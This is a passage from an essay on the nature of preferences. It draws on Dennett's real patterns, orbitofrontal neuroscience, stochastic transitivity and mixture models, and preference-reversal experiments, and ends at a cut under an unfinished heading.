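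Dennett also argued that a pattern can have effects. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step, depending on their current state and how many of their neighbours are on. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. No cell moves, and one can compute everything without mentioning gliders, but someone who knows about them can predict what will happen much faster. Dennett thought that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has found a causal power. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to the people who pass predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour does. Calling Mara's preference a pattern therefore doesn't show that it is unreal, or that it can't help explain what she does next.

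Dennett's realism can leave conflicting interpretations of a person unresolved. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman differently. Each predicts her well over many years and treats the failures as noise. They may still disagree about whether she will take her own life, and Dennett held that there might be no deeper fact to make one interpretation right and the other wrong. Mara's smoking could be a similar case. One observer sees a smoker who has occasional fits of guilt, and another sees a woman who wants to stop and has occasional fits of weakness. If both predict her equally well, Dennett's test cannot determine which of them has understood her. *Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is well realised, a short program can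 carry out the interpretation. This test might separate the two readings of Mara if one of them corresponds more simply to what goes on in her brain.

A clear pattern can also form without being copied from a clear original. Dennett produced a second set of striped pictures by scattering dots in loose clusters, then repeatedly picking three neighbouring dots in a column and changing all three to the majority colour. Sharp edges gradually appeared, though no step drew any bars. Consistent choices could arise in a similar way, so they are weak evidence that the chooser has a ranking stored in her head.

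### Changing one choice and leaving the rest alone

Worley's second premise is that preferences come causally after decisions. Beck offers a way to test such claims, based on the idea that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Suppose Mara chooses an apple over an orange at breakfast. In the afternoon, she chooses a coin toss that might win her an apple over one that might win her an orange. If her preference were only a pattern in her choices, and it helped explain her afternoon choice, then the breakfast choice would have to cause the afternoon one.

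Someone could change Mara's breakfast choice alone by jogging her arm so that her hand closes on the orange, leaving everything in her head as it was. Beck compares this to a Marx Brothers scene in which a lemonade seller keeps reaching for his hat and ending up with a different one. We would still expect Mara to gamble for the apple. The two choices go together because the same thing in her produced both.

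An earlier choice sometimes changes a later one, as when Mara notices her own habits and starts to think of herself as an apple person. But it does so by changing her mind, which a jogged arm would not do. Beck's argument therefore counts against treating a preference as the record of past choices while also using it to explain new ones. Vredenburgh (2023) argues in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* that behavioural preferences can still explain choices causally, and do so well when many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Tony's pizza would be such a case. But it is hard to see how the explanation could succeed unless Tony had some lasting property that each mechanism could supply in turn.

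Worley could accept nearly all of this, since the process that makes a decision exists before the decision. The remaining dispute is about what that process contains, especially whether any part of it evaluates the options before the person chooses.

### Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

The best evidence on that question comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The method depends on finding the point where a monkey is indifferent. Suppose it takes one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, takes four drops of apple over one of grape, and divides its choices evenly when the offer is three drops of apple against one of grape. For that monkey, one drop of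 grape is worth three of apple, so the experimenters can put every offer on a single scale and look for neurons whose firing follows this scale more closely than it follows the volume of juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found some neurons that tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some that tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose, and some that tracked which juice it chose.

These findings don't show whether the neurons help cause the monkey's choices, because the value scale is derived from those choices. A neuron that follows the scale might help produce the choice, or might only respond to something else that accompanies it. To test this, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed small electric currents through the region while rhesus monkeys were choosing.

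Neurons for the two juices lie mixed together, so a current excites both kinds, and their effects might be expected to cancel. The experimenters solved this problem by using the neurons' adaptation to the range of values on offer. Suppose that grape offers run from 0 to 10 units of value in one session and apple offers from 0 to 5, and that each group of neurons covers its range with a span of 20 spikes per second. If the current adds two spikes per second to each group, a tenth of that span, it adds the equivalent of one unit of value to grape but only half a unit to apple. The current should therefore push the monkey towards the juice with the wider range.

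A weak current of about 50 microamps did bias the monkeys' choices in that direction. Currents of 100 microamps or more interfered with both how the monkeys valued the juices and how they compared them, and their choices became more erratic. The weak current's effect is more informative because almost any disturbance of the brain might make choices worse, but it is hard to see why a general disturbance would favour whichever juice had the wider range that day.

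This is good evidence that some kind of evaluation comes before a choice and helps cause it, at least when monkeys choose between juices. It is hard to reconcile with a version of the second premise that treats valuing as only a description observers supply afterwards. But it fits Worley's account quite well, because Worley also thinks that signals of good and bad drive decisions. People with damage to this part of the brain can still make choices, though less consistently, so it can't be the only source of choices.

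### Choosing without computing values

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, question whether the brain computes economic value at all, meaning a single quantity that puts juice, money and rest on one scale. They claim that the brain doesn't ordinarily use such a quantity to choose. Economists infer value from choices, they argue, so finding neurons that vary with it doesn't show that those neurons exist to represent it. People often seem to choose by simple rules, without computing a total value for each option. An animal can also learn directly which action to take in which situation. If reaching left for the red cup has gone well before, it becomes more likely to reach left again, without needing to work out what the cup's contents are worth.

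Stimulation experiments answer part of this case by showing that activity in the region affects choices, and that the effect depends on the range of values. They don't settle whether the quantity involved is value in the full economic sense or something narrower, such as how strongly the animal expects a particular juice. Hayden and Niv's alternative would also look rather like a lasting preference to an observer, since a learned habit persists overnight. It would count against the structural view mainly because a habit of reaching left involves no judgement that one thing is better than another.

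A study of rats suggests that both sides may be right about different choices (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020, *Processing in lateral orbitofrontal cortex is required to estimate subjective preference during initial, but not established, economic choice*). The experimenters trained rats to choose between pairs of food pellets, then switched off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex during new choices. The rats still chose well between familiar pairs in new amounts. When the experimenters paired two familiar pellets for the first time, even rats with normally working brains had trouble at first deciding which they preferred, and switching off the lateral part of the region made this worse.

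Like Hausman with the bran flakes and toast, these rats knew both foods well but had never had to choose between them. If they had kept every food in one ranked list, the new choice should have been easy, because they would only have had to look up two positions. Instead they seem to have worked out a preference when they first needed it and relied on it afterwards. The experimenters thought that established choices draw on a kind of internal map of the goods, which the animal has to extend when something new comes up. Rats may not be a good guide to people, who can think about a comparison in advance, but the result is a reason not to infer a stored ordering from a well-practised choice.

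Recordings over longer periods are similarly mixed. Jue Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal remapping and circuit persistence in economic decisions*, found that when monkeys began choosing between a new pair of juices, neurons that had represented one juice came to represent a different one. The circuit's organisation stayed the same, and two neurons that had supported the same choice before the change generally did so after it. Zhang, Livi and colleagues (2024), in *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable*, followed individual neurons in mice for up to 20 weeks as the animals chose between flavours. Most neurons kept the same role, with only modest drift.

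Given this evidence, Worley's first premise looks too strong. The process that produces decisions has parts that stay much the same for months, and experimenters can identify them and act on them separately. But while a neuron that reliably signals the value of an offer shows that the animal evaluates its options in the same way each time, given the same inputs, it does not show that the neuron stores a ranking.

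That could be enough for the structural view. If Mara keeps her standards for fruit and applies them reliably, she will choose as though she had a stored ranking, even if she works the ranking out again every morning. Whether she stores it or works it out each time begins to matter when she arrives at a different ranking.

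## The same choice repeated: what statistical consistency shows

People rank options differently even when little around them has changed. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1969 that people facing the same pair of options repeatedly "often choose x in some instances and y in others". Tversky attributed this to "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process" and suggested defining preference in terms of probabilities.

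To study the fluctuation, an experimenter has to offer the same pair many times and keep the context as steady as possible. Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between. This kind of experiment gives an estimate of P(A,B) for every pair. Transitivity is a condition on rankings, and a ranking either puts apples above oranges or doesn't. It therefore doesn't apply directly to probabilities, such as a 70% chance that Mara picks apples. Researchers have translated transitivity into conditions on probabilities in several ways, and a person can satisfy one while violating another.

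### Transitivity for people who waver

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if Mara picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also picks A over C at least half the time. It doesn't matter how far above half these rates are. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that this is exactly the condition under which a utility function can give the higher number in each pair to the option she picks more often.

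Strong stochastic transitivity takes the size of the choice probabilities into account. If A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then P(A,C) must be at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C). A's advantage over C combines its advantage over B with B's advantage over C, so it should be easier to notice than either.

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a stricter rule in 1959. Each option has a positive strength *v*, and people choose in proportion to strength:

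P(A,B) = *v*(A) / (*v*(A) + *v*(B)).

Suppose apples have strength 6 for Mara, oranges 3 and pears 1. She picks apples over oranges 6/9 of the time (0.67), oranges over pears 3/4 of the time (0.75) and apples over pears 6/7 of the time (0.86). The odds are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1. Under Luce's rule, the third is always the product of the first two, so anyone who follows the rule satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. An observer could also use her percentages to calculate the ratios between the strengths, which an ordering alone doesn't provide.

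Luce's rule is one of the random utility models, in which each option has a fixed utility *u* plus a random disturbance *ε*, and the person takes the option with the higher total at that moment:

P(A,B) = Prob(*u*(A) + *ε*(A) > *u*(B) + *ε*(B)).

The disturbance might come from mood, new information or whatever else is on her mind. The totals at any moment are numbers, so they rank the options. If we put no restrictions on how the disturbances for different options are related, a random utility model is therefore equivalent to the mixture model, in which each choice follows a transitive ordering drawn at random from a fixed distribution over orderings. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, credit this result to Block and Marschak (1960).

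In the mixture model, a person draws once for each choice. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which the person keeps drawing valuations, averages them, and stops when she feels confident enough. Suppose 60% of Mara's valuations favour apples over oranges, and apples also come out ahead on average. She will then choose apples at least 60% of the time, and the longer she deliberates, the closer she gets to always choosing them. So even if she has a fixed stock of valuations, her choice percentages needn't match the proportions in it. Choices in this model always satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they can violate the strong version.

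### Two worked examples

The mixture model puts a limit on choice probabilities. Any ordering that places A above B and B above C also places A above C. The share of orderings with both of those features is at least P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1, so P(A,C) can't be lower than that. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

The inequality has to hold for every three options, taken in every order. Song and colleagues explain that, for sets of up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all these inequalities fit some mixture of orderings.

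Suppose a person's choices give P(A,B) and P(B,C) of 0.9 and P(A,C) of 0.6. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, since all three probabilities are above 0.5. But the left side of the triangle inequality is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1. If her choices came from a mixture of transitive orderings, 90% of those orderings would put A above B and 90% would put B above C. At least 80% would then do both, and so put A above C. She picks A over C only 60% of the time, so no such mixture could produce her choices.

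But a person with a single, stable ranking could produce them by making mistakes. She might rank A above B above C and choose wrongly in 10% of the easy comparisons, A with B and B with C, but in 40% of those between A and C, perhaps because A and C are hard to compare directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a similar example, inspired by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, with error rates of 5% and 25%.

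For the opposite case, return to Mara's three criteria for fruit. Suppose that she no longer weighs them together, but goes by whichever one comes to mind, each a third of the time. Writing A, B and C for apple, orange and pear, her orderings are ABC on sweetness, BCA on price and CAB on ease of eating. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. So P(A,B) and P(B,C) are 2/3 and P(A,C) is 1/3, which gives

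2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

The mixture model holds because we built the choices from transitive orderings. But the majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

If Mara instead chose whichever fruit was better on at least two criteria, as she did before, she would make the same circle of choices every time. The left side would then be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which violates the triangle inequality. The inequality can therefore distinguish someone who switches between orderly rankings from someone who always chooses in a circle, even though a majority count gives the same cycle for both.

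| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | holds | holds | fits |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | holds | fails | fits |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | holds | fails | does not fit |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | fits |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | fails | fails | does not fit |

"Stochastically consistent" can therefore mean several things. If weak stochastic transitivity holds, a single ranking summarises what the person usually chooses, though individual choices may depart from it for any reason. If the mixture model holds, a ranking could lie behind every choice, but the person may have no single ranking. Worley's argument depends on people's choice distributions violating the conditions for a utility function. If Mara's majority choices formed a cycle, no utility function could represent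 what she usually picks, but this would not show that any single choice failed to follow a ranking.

### What choice probabilities leave open

Even when the mixture model fits, the choice percentages often do not determine which mixture produced them. Suppose Mara picks each of the three fruits half the time against each of the others. Half her choices might follow the order apple, orange, pear, and the other half the reverse. Or she might follow all six possible orders equally often. Both mixtures produce the same percentages, but in the first she has two settled, opposed points of view, while in the second she has nothing we would want to call a view.

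The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Three fruits make three pairs and six orderings, while five gambles make ten pairs and 120 orderings, leaving far more unknown shares than probabilities to infer them from. Offering all three fruits at once would help. If Mara alternated between two opposite rankings, she would never take the orange, because it is in the middle of both. If she followed all six orderings, she would take it a third of the time. In the cyclic example, however, the choice probabilities fit only one mixture, equal shares of ABC, BCA and CAB.

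The timing of the changes also matters. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) identifies the assumption that people draw a new ranking from the mixture for each choice. If Mara instead kept one ranking all day and changed it only overnight, her long-run percentages could be the same, but her choices on any given day would fit a single ranking perfectly. Percentages don't show which answers occur together, so researchers need to examine that too if they want to know whether preferences last.

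Choice probabilities also can't always distinguish a shifting ranking from a fixed one with errors. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that a person who always ranks A above B above C could produce the same cycle of two-thirds majorities as Mara. The errors would have to be lopsided to a psychologically far-fetched degree, with the person picking C over A two times in three while rare, large errors in A's favour kept the average error at zero.

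Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) prove a more general result in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*. They consider people whose valuation of each option depends on what else is available, which allows nontransitive preferences, and who choose in proportion to those valuations. If raising an option's own value makes people choose it more often (the formal condition is somewhat stronger), a transitive model can reproduce all their choice probabilities. In that model, each option has a fixed value and the person likes to spread her choices across options. Fosgerau and Rehbeck conclude that distinguishing people with nontransitive preferences from those the transitive model describes would require another kind of evidence, such as response times or brain imaging.

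### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed his gambles to produce cycles. Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues later used the same design, offering people a 29% chance of $500, a 32% chance of $475, a 35% chance of $450, a 38% chance of $425 and a 41% chance of $400. Someone might ignore a three-point difference in the odds and choose the bigger prize. She would then take $500 over $475, $475 over $450, and so on down to $425 over $400. But between $500 and $400, she would notice the 12-point difference and take the better odds, completing the cycle.

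Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky reported that some people systematically violated transitivity with gambles of this sort. The finding remained controversial, partly because his statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true ordering.

Regenwetter and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Tversky had tested weak stochastic transitivity, which a person can violate while following a transitive ordering on every choice, as Mara does with her three criteria. They reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people or animals, using mixture models instead. *Transitivity of Preferences* reports that the data from many of these studies are consistent with transitive preferences, even though researchers had designed the studies to bring out intransitive choices.

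Later experiments have had mixed results. *Risky decision making* cites three attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment that did not find his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe six replications in which many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a violation, since majority cycles are compatible with the mixture model. But their predictability counts against the idea that the cycles are accidents. A model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time also fitted most of the individuals Ranyard and Taylor reviewed.

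### Choices after damage to the frontal lobe

The most informative use of the mixture model so far is in a study of people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain that includes the orbitofrontal cortex. Earlier researchers had found that people with this damage more often make circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. These patients might have lost the ability to rank things and be choosing by rules that form no order, or they might still rank things but change their rankings more often than other people do.

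Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tried to find out which. They tested 13 people with this damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. In each category, five items made ten pairs, and each pair came up 15 times, usually over two sessions on different days. To make the choices hard, they used artworks and chocolate bars that people tend to like about equally, and gambles with the same average payout. They also spaced out the repetitions and varied the choices around them so that people could not easily answer from memory.

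Each person took three tests, one per category, for a total of 129. Yu and colleagues count 124 as consistent with the mixture model, but their individual results include six significant violations, which would leave 123. None of the violations came from anyone with ventromedial damage. Five came from healthy people and one from the group with other frontal damage, and all but one concerned gambles. Chance alone should produce a few apparent violations in 129 tests at the usual 5% threshold. But four of the six had p-values that rounded to 0.00, so some healthy people probably violated the model when choosing between gambles.

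The patients with ventromedial damage were nevertheless more changeable. Yu and colleagues fitted each person's choices and response times to a drift diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random jitter, until it reaches a threshold. The jitter averaged 0.12 for these patients, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for patients with other frontal damage. No other parameter differed significantly between the groups, including how strongly people were drawn towards the item they usually ranked higher. In separate choices that people made only once, about 10% of the ventromedial patients' choices went against their overall ranking, compared with about 6% for healthy people. The figure for patients with other frontal damage was 9%, which Yu and colleagues had not expected.

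They conclude that people need the ventromedial frontal lobe for strong and reliable preferences, but not for transitive ones. There is good evidence that the patients' choices waver, but the evidence for transitivity is weaker than their perfect record suggests, because wavering makes the test easier to pass. If all of someone's choice probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the left side of the triangle inequality can't exceed 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, whatever the pattern of choices. A person who tossed a coin every time would fit the mixture model perfectly. One patient chose the artwork they usually favoured only 53% to 73% of the time, depending on the pair, and choices that close to even could hardly have failed the test.

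Yu and colleagues point out that only 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five items satisfy the inequalities. The test is therefore demanding for a person with firm habits, whose probabilities could be anywhere, but not for someone whose probabilities are all near 50%. The patients' usual rankings still influenced their choices about as strongly as other people's did, which is better evidence that the patients were not just guessing.

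When a test fails to reject the mixture model, shifting transitive rankings could have produced the choices, but so could coin tosses or a mild cycle that the experiment was too small to detect. If the true probability of a choice is 0.5, an estimate from 15 repetitions will typically be off by about 0.13. Rejecting the model doesn't rule out a fixed ranking, because a person who has one can still fail the test if their errors are uneven.

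One remedy is to ask which of several models fits each person best. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) did this in a commentary on Kalenscher's *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, using data from the 30 people in that experiment. The original experimenters had classified 18 of them as intransitive, using an index they had invented. Brown and colleagues compared two transitive models, the mixture model and weak stochastic transitivity, with models that allow cycles. The transitive models fitted 14 people best, and the evidence for nine was too weak to decide. Models that allow cycles fitted the other seven best, so intransitivity still appeared, but much less often than the index had suggested.

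### Using response times to find real cycles

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to get around the limits of choice data. People generally choose more slowly and make more mistakes when their preference is weak. If apparent cycles came only from mistakes, we would expect most of them to include at least one slow choice.

Their method makes this exact. Take all the times a person has chosen between x and y, set a deadline, and count only the choices she made before it. If x is at least level with y for every possible deadline, and ahead for some, then she prefers x, however her errors are distributed. In symbols, let X(t) be the share of all her choices between the two that went to x within time t, and Y(t) the share that went to y within the same time. The requirement is that

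X(t) ≥ Y(t) for every t,

with strict inequality for some t. A cycle is genuine, on this method, only if every preference in it passes.

One participant in Kalenscher's experiment chose the $400 gamble over the $425 one 65% of the time, the $425 over the $450 90% of the time, and the $450 over the $400 60% of the time. All three preferences passed the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this person as nontransitive. If both papers number the participants in the same way, Brown and colleagues had found that the mixture model fitted this same person best. The percentages break the triangle inequality, with a total of 1.15, but the violation is small enough that it could be due to chance.

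Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to Kalenscher's data and to an experiment in which 60 people each made 960 choices. Of the sets of gambles that could form a cycle, the method could establish all the preferences for only 54% in Kalenscher's experiment and 21% in the larger one. Of those sets, on average, 14% were circular in Kalenscher's experiment and 19% in the larger one. Some of the remaining sets may also be circular.

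The most common pattern was a series of inconsistent trades. People repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a lot more money, which took them back to where they had started.

This is the best evidence that some people have genuinely circular preferences, though Alós-Ferrer and colleagues overstate it when they call it conclusive. The theorem is about a person's true choice probabilities and response times, but the experimenters estimated them from 20 repetitions of each pair in one experiment and 48 in the other, so some of the cycles could be due to sampling error. The theorem also requires that stronger preferences speed up choices in the same way for every pair. Both experiments used gambles chosen because they might produce cycles, so the percentages don't show how common cycles are in ordinary life.

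These people's choices are a problem for both accounts of preference. They follow a predictable pattern, so they have more structure than a defender of the statistical view might expect. But the pattern does not form an ordering, so no utility function represents it.

### Varying an answer on purpose

Most models of probabilistic choice treat variation in a person's choices as unintended. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people sometimes intend it. They gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries and repeated each one three times, spaced well apart and without warning. Later they asked seven of the same questions three times in a row, after telling the students they would. The computer picked one round at random to pay out, so nobody could gain by building a balanced portfolio of lotteries.

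When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all of this variation was on hard questions, where each lottery had some advantage over the other. In one of these, one lottery paid 38 tokens with a 75% chance and 77 with a 25% chance, while the other paid 16 or 94 with equal chances. Hardly anyone changed their answer on questions where one lottery was clearly better.

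Changes of mood cannot easily explain the second result, because the same question came up again immediately. In a questionnaire at the end, 79% of the students who had given different answers to the same question in a row said they had done so deliberately, and they typically mentioned hedging or diversifying. On some questions, students could also pay one token to have the computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. However, the token was worth only five cents, and they lost it only if that round was selected for payment.

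Hedging can make sense if someone values things by more than one standard and wants to avoid doing badly by any of them. Suppose lottery p is worth 10 and q is worth 2 by one standard, while p is worth 2 and q is worth 10 by another. Whichever lottery she picks is worth only 2 by one of the standards. To simplify slightly, a fair coin flip between them is worth 6 by both. If she judges each option by its lower value, she prefers the coin flip to either lottery. Her answers to the repeated question would then be as inconsistent as possible, even though her attitude stays the same.

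Agranov and Ortoleva's results rule out models in which a person's utility function stays fixed while the same question is repeated, but not models in which it shifts from second to second. Other experimenters disagree about the explanation. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the finding that people keep varying their answers, and linked the variation to conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, rather than to the difficulty of the task. But in an experiment Adeney describes in *Motivating Mixtures*, ordinary stochastic choice explained most of the choices of a mixture, and a real taste for mixing explained few.

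If even some of the variation is deliberate, high choice variability is poor evidence that a person lacks lasting evaluations. The mixture model would also be misleading about someone who varies her choices deliberately. It would fit her percentages, but none of her individual answers would express a ranking of the two lotteries, because she prefers to leave the outcome partly to chance.

### Moral judgements on different days

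Nearly all these experiments use low-stakes choices about gambles, paintings and snacks. In *Moral Change or Noise* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated moral questions instead, to find out what an AI system should learn from people whose moral views change. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six scenarios came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

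When a scenario about who should receive a kidney was repeated, people went against their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. They were more consistent when nearly every consideration favoured the same patient than when some considerations favoured each. People who took more features into account, and people who took longer to answer, also changed their answers more often. These judgements are therefore far from random, but quite a few of them could have gone the other way.

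Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. A person's models were slightly less similar when the sessions were further apart. The researchers then grouped people by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. In one group of 55 people, answers varied but the fitted models stayed much the same. A defender of the structural view would predict this pattern for someone with lasting standards who finds the cases close. In another group of 153, the weights seemed to change as well, and AI models trained on each person's answers predicted this group's answers least accurately.

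We can't easily tell how much of that apparent change in weights was real. If a person's answers are noisy, a model fitted to 60 of them will give different weights each time, even if their standards never change. Keswani and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved since the first session by keeping a running total of squared changes, which could only go up. They acknowledge that people's choices, even over several sessions, don't show the reasons for the change. Someone who uses fewer features in a later session may have worked out what matters to them, or may just be tired.

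Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and swapped which patient appeared on the left so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated scenarios. Some of the changed answers may therefore be due to the layout rather than the passing of time.

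## The same choice in a different setting: how far context decides

Experimenters who repeat a question usually try to keep its context the same. Others change something that should not matter, such as the wording or the way people give their answer, to see whether the answer changes.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic concluded from two decades of such experiments that people often construct their preferences while answering. He compares many preferences to the calls of a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them". People put these preferences together on the spot from whatever considerations are salient at the time. They might start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or look for a reason they could give to others.

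Slovic makes this claim about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires, and that the brain improvises every thought as it is needed. In his account, people are still fairly consistent because each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, as a judge draws on precedent. This brings his view much closer to the structural view, because if Mara's precedents reliably lead her to the same fruit, something lasting guides her choices, even if it isn't a list of preferences. The two views still conflict when a trivial change of setting leads her to draw on different precedents and reach a different answer.

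### Four reasons for a changed answer

Suppose a researcher asks Mara the same question twice and gets two different answers. She may have no attitude on the subject and tick a box just to be helpful, as she might if asked to rate two brands of printer toner. Or she may construct a preference as she answers. If the question is how much she would pay to protect a wetland she has never seen, she has relevant concerns, such as birds and taxes, but her answer may depend on which she thinks of first.

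Mara may instead have a stable preference that depends on circumstances, such as for apples during the week and oranges at weekends. A single interview can easily miss this. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* points out that a person can be wrong about what she will want tomorrow, which is a reason to study preferences over time. Finally, the measurement may have failed, perhaps because Mara misread the scale and gave her favourite fruit the lowest score.

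Some tests help separate these cases. If Mara's preference is conditional, she will give the same answer every Saturday, however the researcher words the question. If she constructs it, new wording will tend to push her answer in a predictable direction. If she has no attitude, her answers will scatter even when nothing changes. If the scale confused her, a clearer one should solve the problem.

### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

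In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students 12 pairs of imaginary bets, and reported the results for six pairs that had no bets in common. Each pair had a safer bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot with a bigger prize. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose one bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and stated the lowest price they would sell it for.

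Someone who used one ranking both to choose between bets and to price them would put the higher price on the bet she had chosen. But 127 of the students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them, which suggests they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

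In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with customers of a Las Vegas casino and found the same effect. For one pair of bets, according to Slovic, 87% of the people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to discredit the finding by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that people were behaving oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They still found the reversals.

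A reversal could mean that a person's preferences run in a circle, or that her price for a bet doesn't match her choices. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell which. Suppose Mara chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. The experimenter offers her $5 in place of each bet. If she keeps the long shot but gives up the safer bet, her choices form a circle. If she takes the $5 both times, her choices are transitive, and she has overpriced the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, while overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds.

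Slovic thinks that asking for an answer in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A related effect can be larger. In a road safety problem, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

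Those experimenters asked most questions only once, so some apparent reversals could have come from wavering. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, dealt with this by asking 184 people to choose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of money. From these choices they estimated the sum each person would choose over the bet half the time. The same people also stated the value of each bet directly four times and chose between the two bets eight times.

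| | Inferred from repeated choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of an 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People whose values contradicted their usual choice between the bets | 13 | 118 |

Of the 184 people, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times. Wavering can't explain such a consistent reversal, and the answers were also orderly within each task. People who stated a high value for one long shot nearly always did so for a similar one (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the value people stated for a long shot was only weakly correlated with the value inferred from their own choices about it (0.17).

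Most people's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and their prices were consistent too, but the choices and prices ranked the bets differently. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either ranking the true preference. The result is strong evidence that people don't consult a single stored ranking of bets to answer every question. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are disordered, since anyone who knows which question people will face can predict their answers quite well.

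The reversals have disappeared in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. These people may have discovered what they had preferred all along or learned to make their answers match, and the prices alone would be the same in either case.

Other changes of context affect preferences less. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) varied both the kind of answer people gave and the mix of gambles they saw. The kind of answer changed how people ranked the gambles, whereas the mix changed the numbers they gave but hardly changed the ranking.

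### Arbitrary numbers and orderly prices

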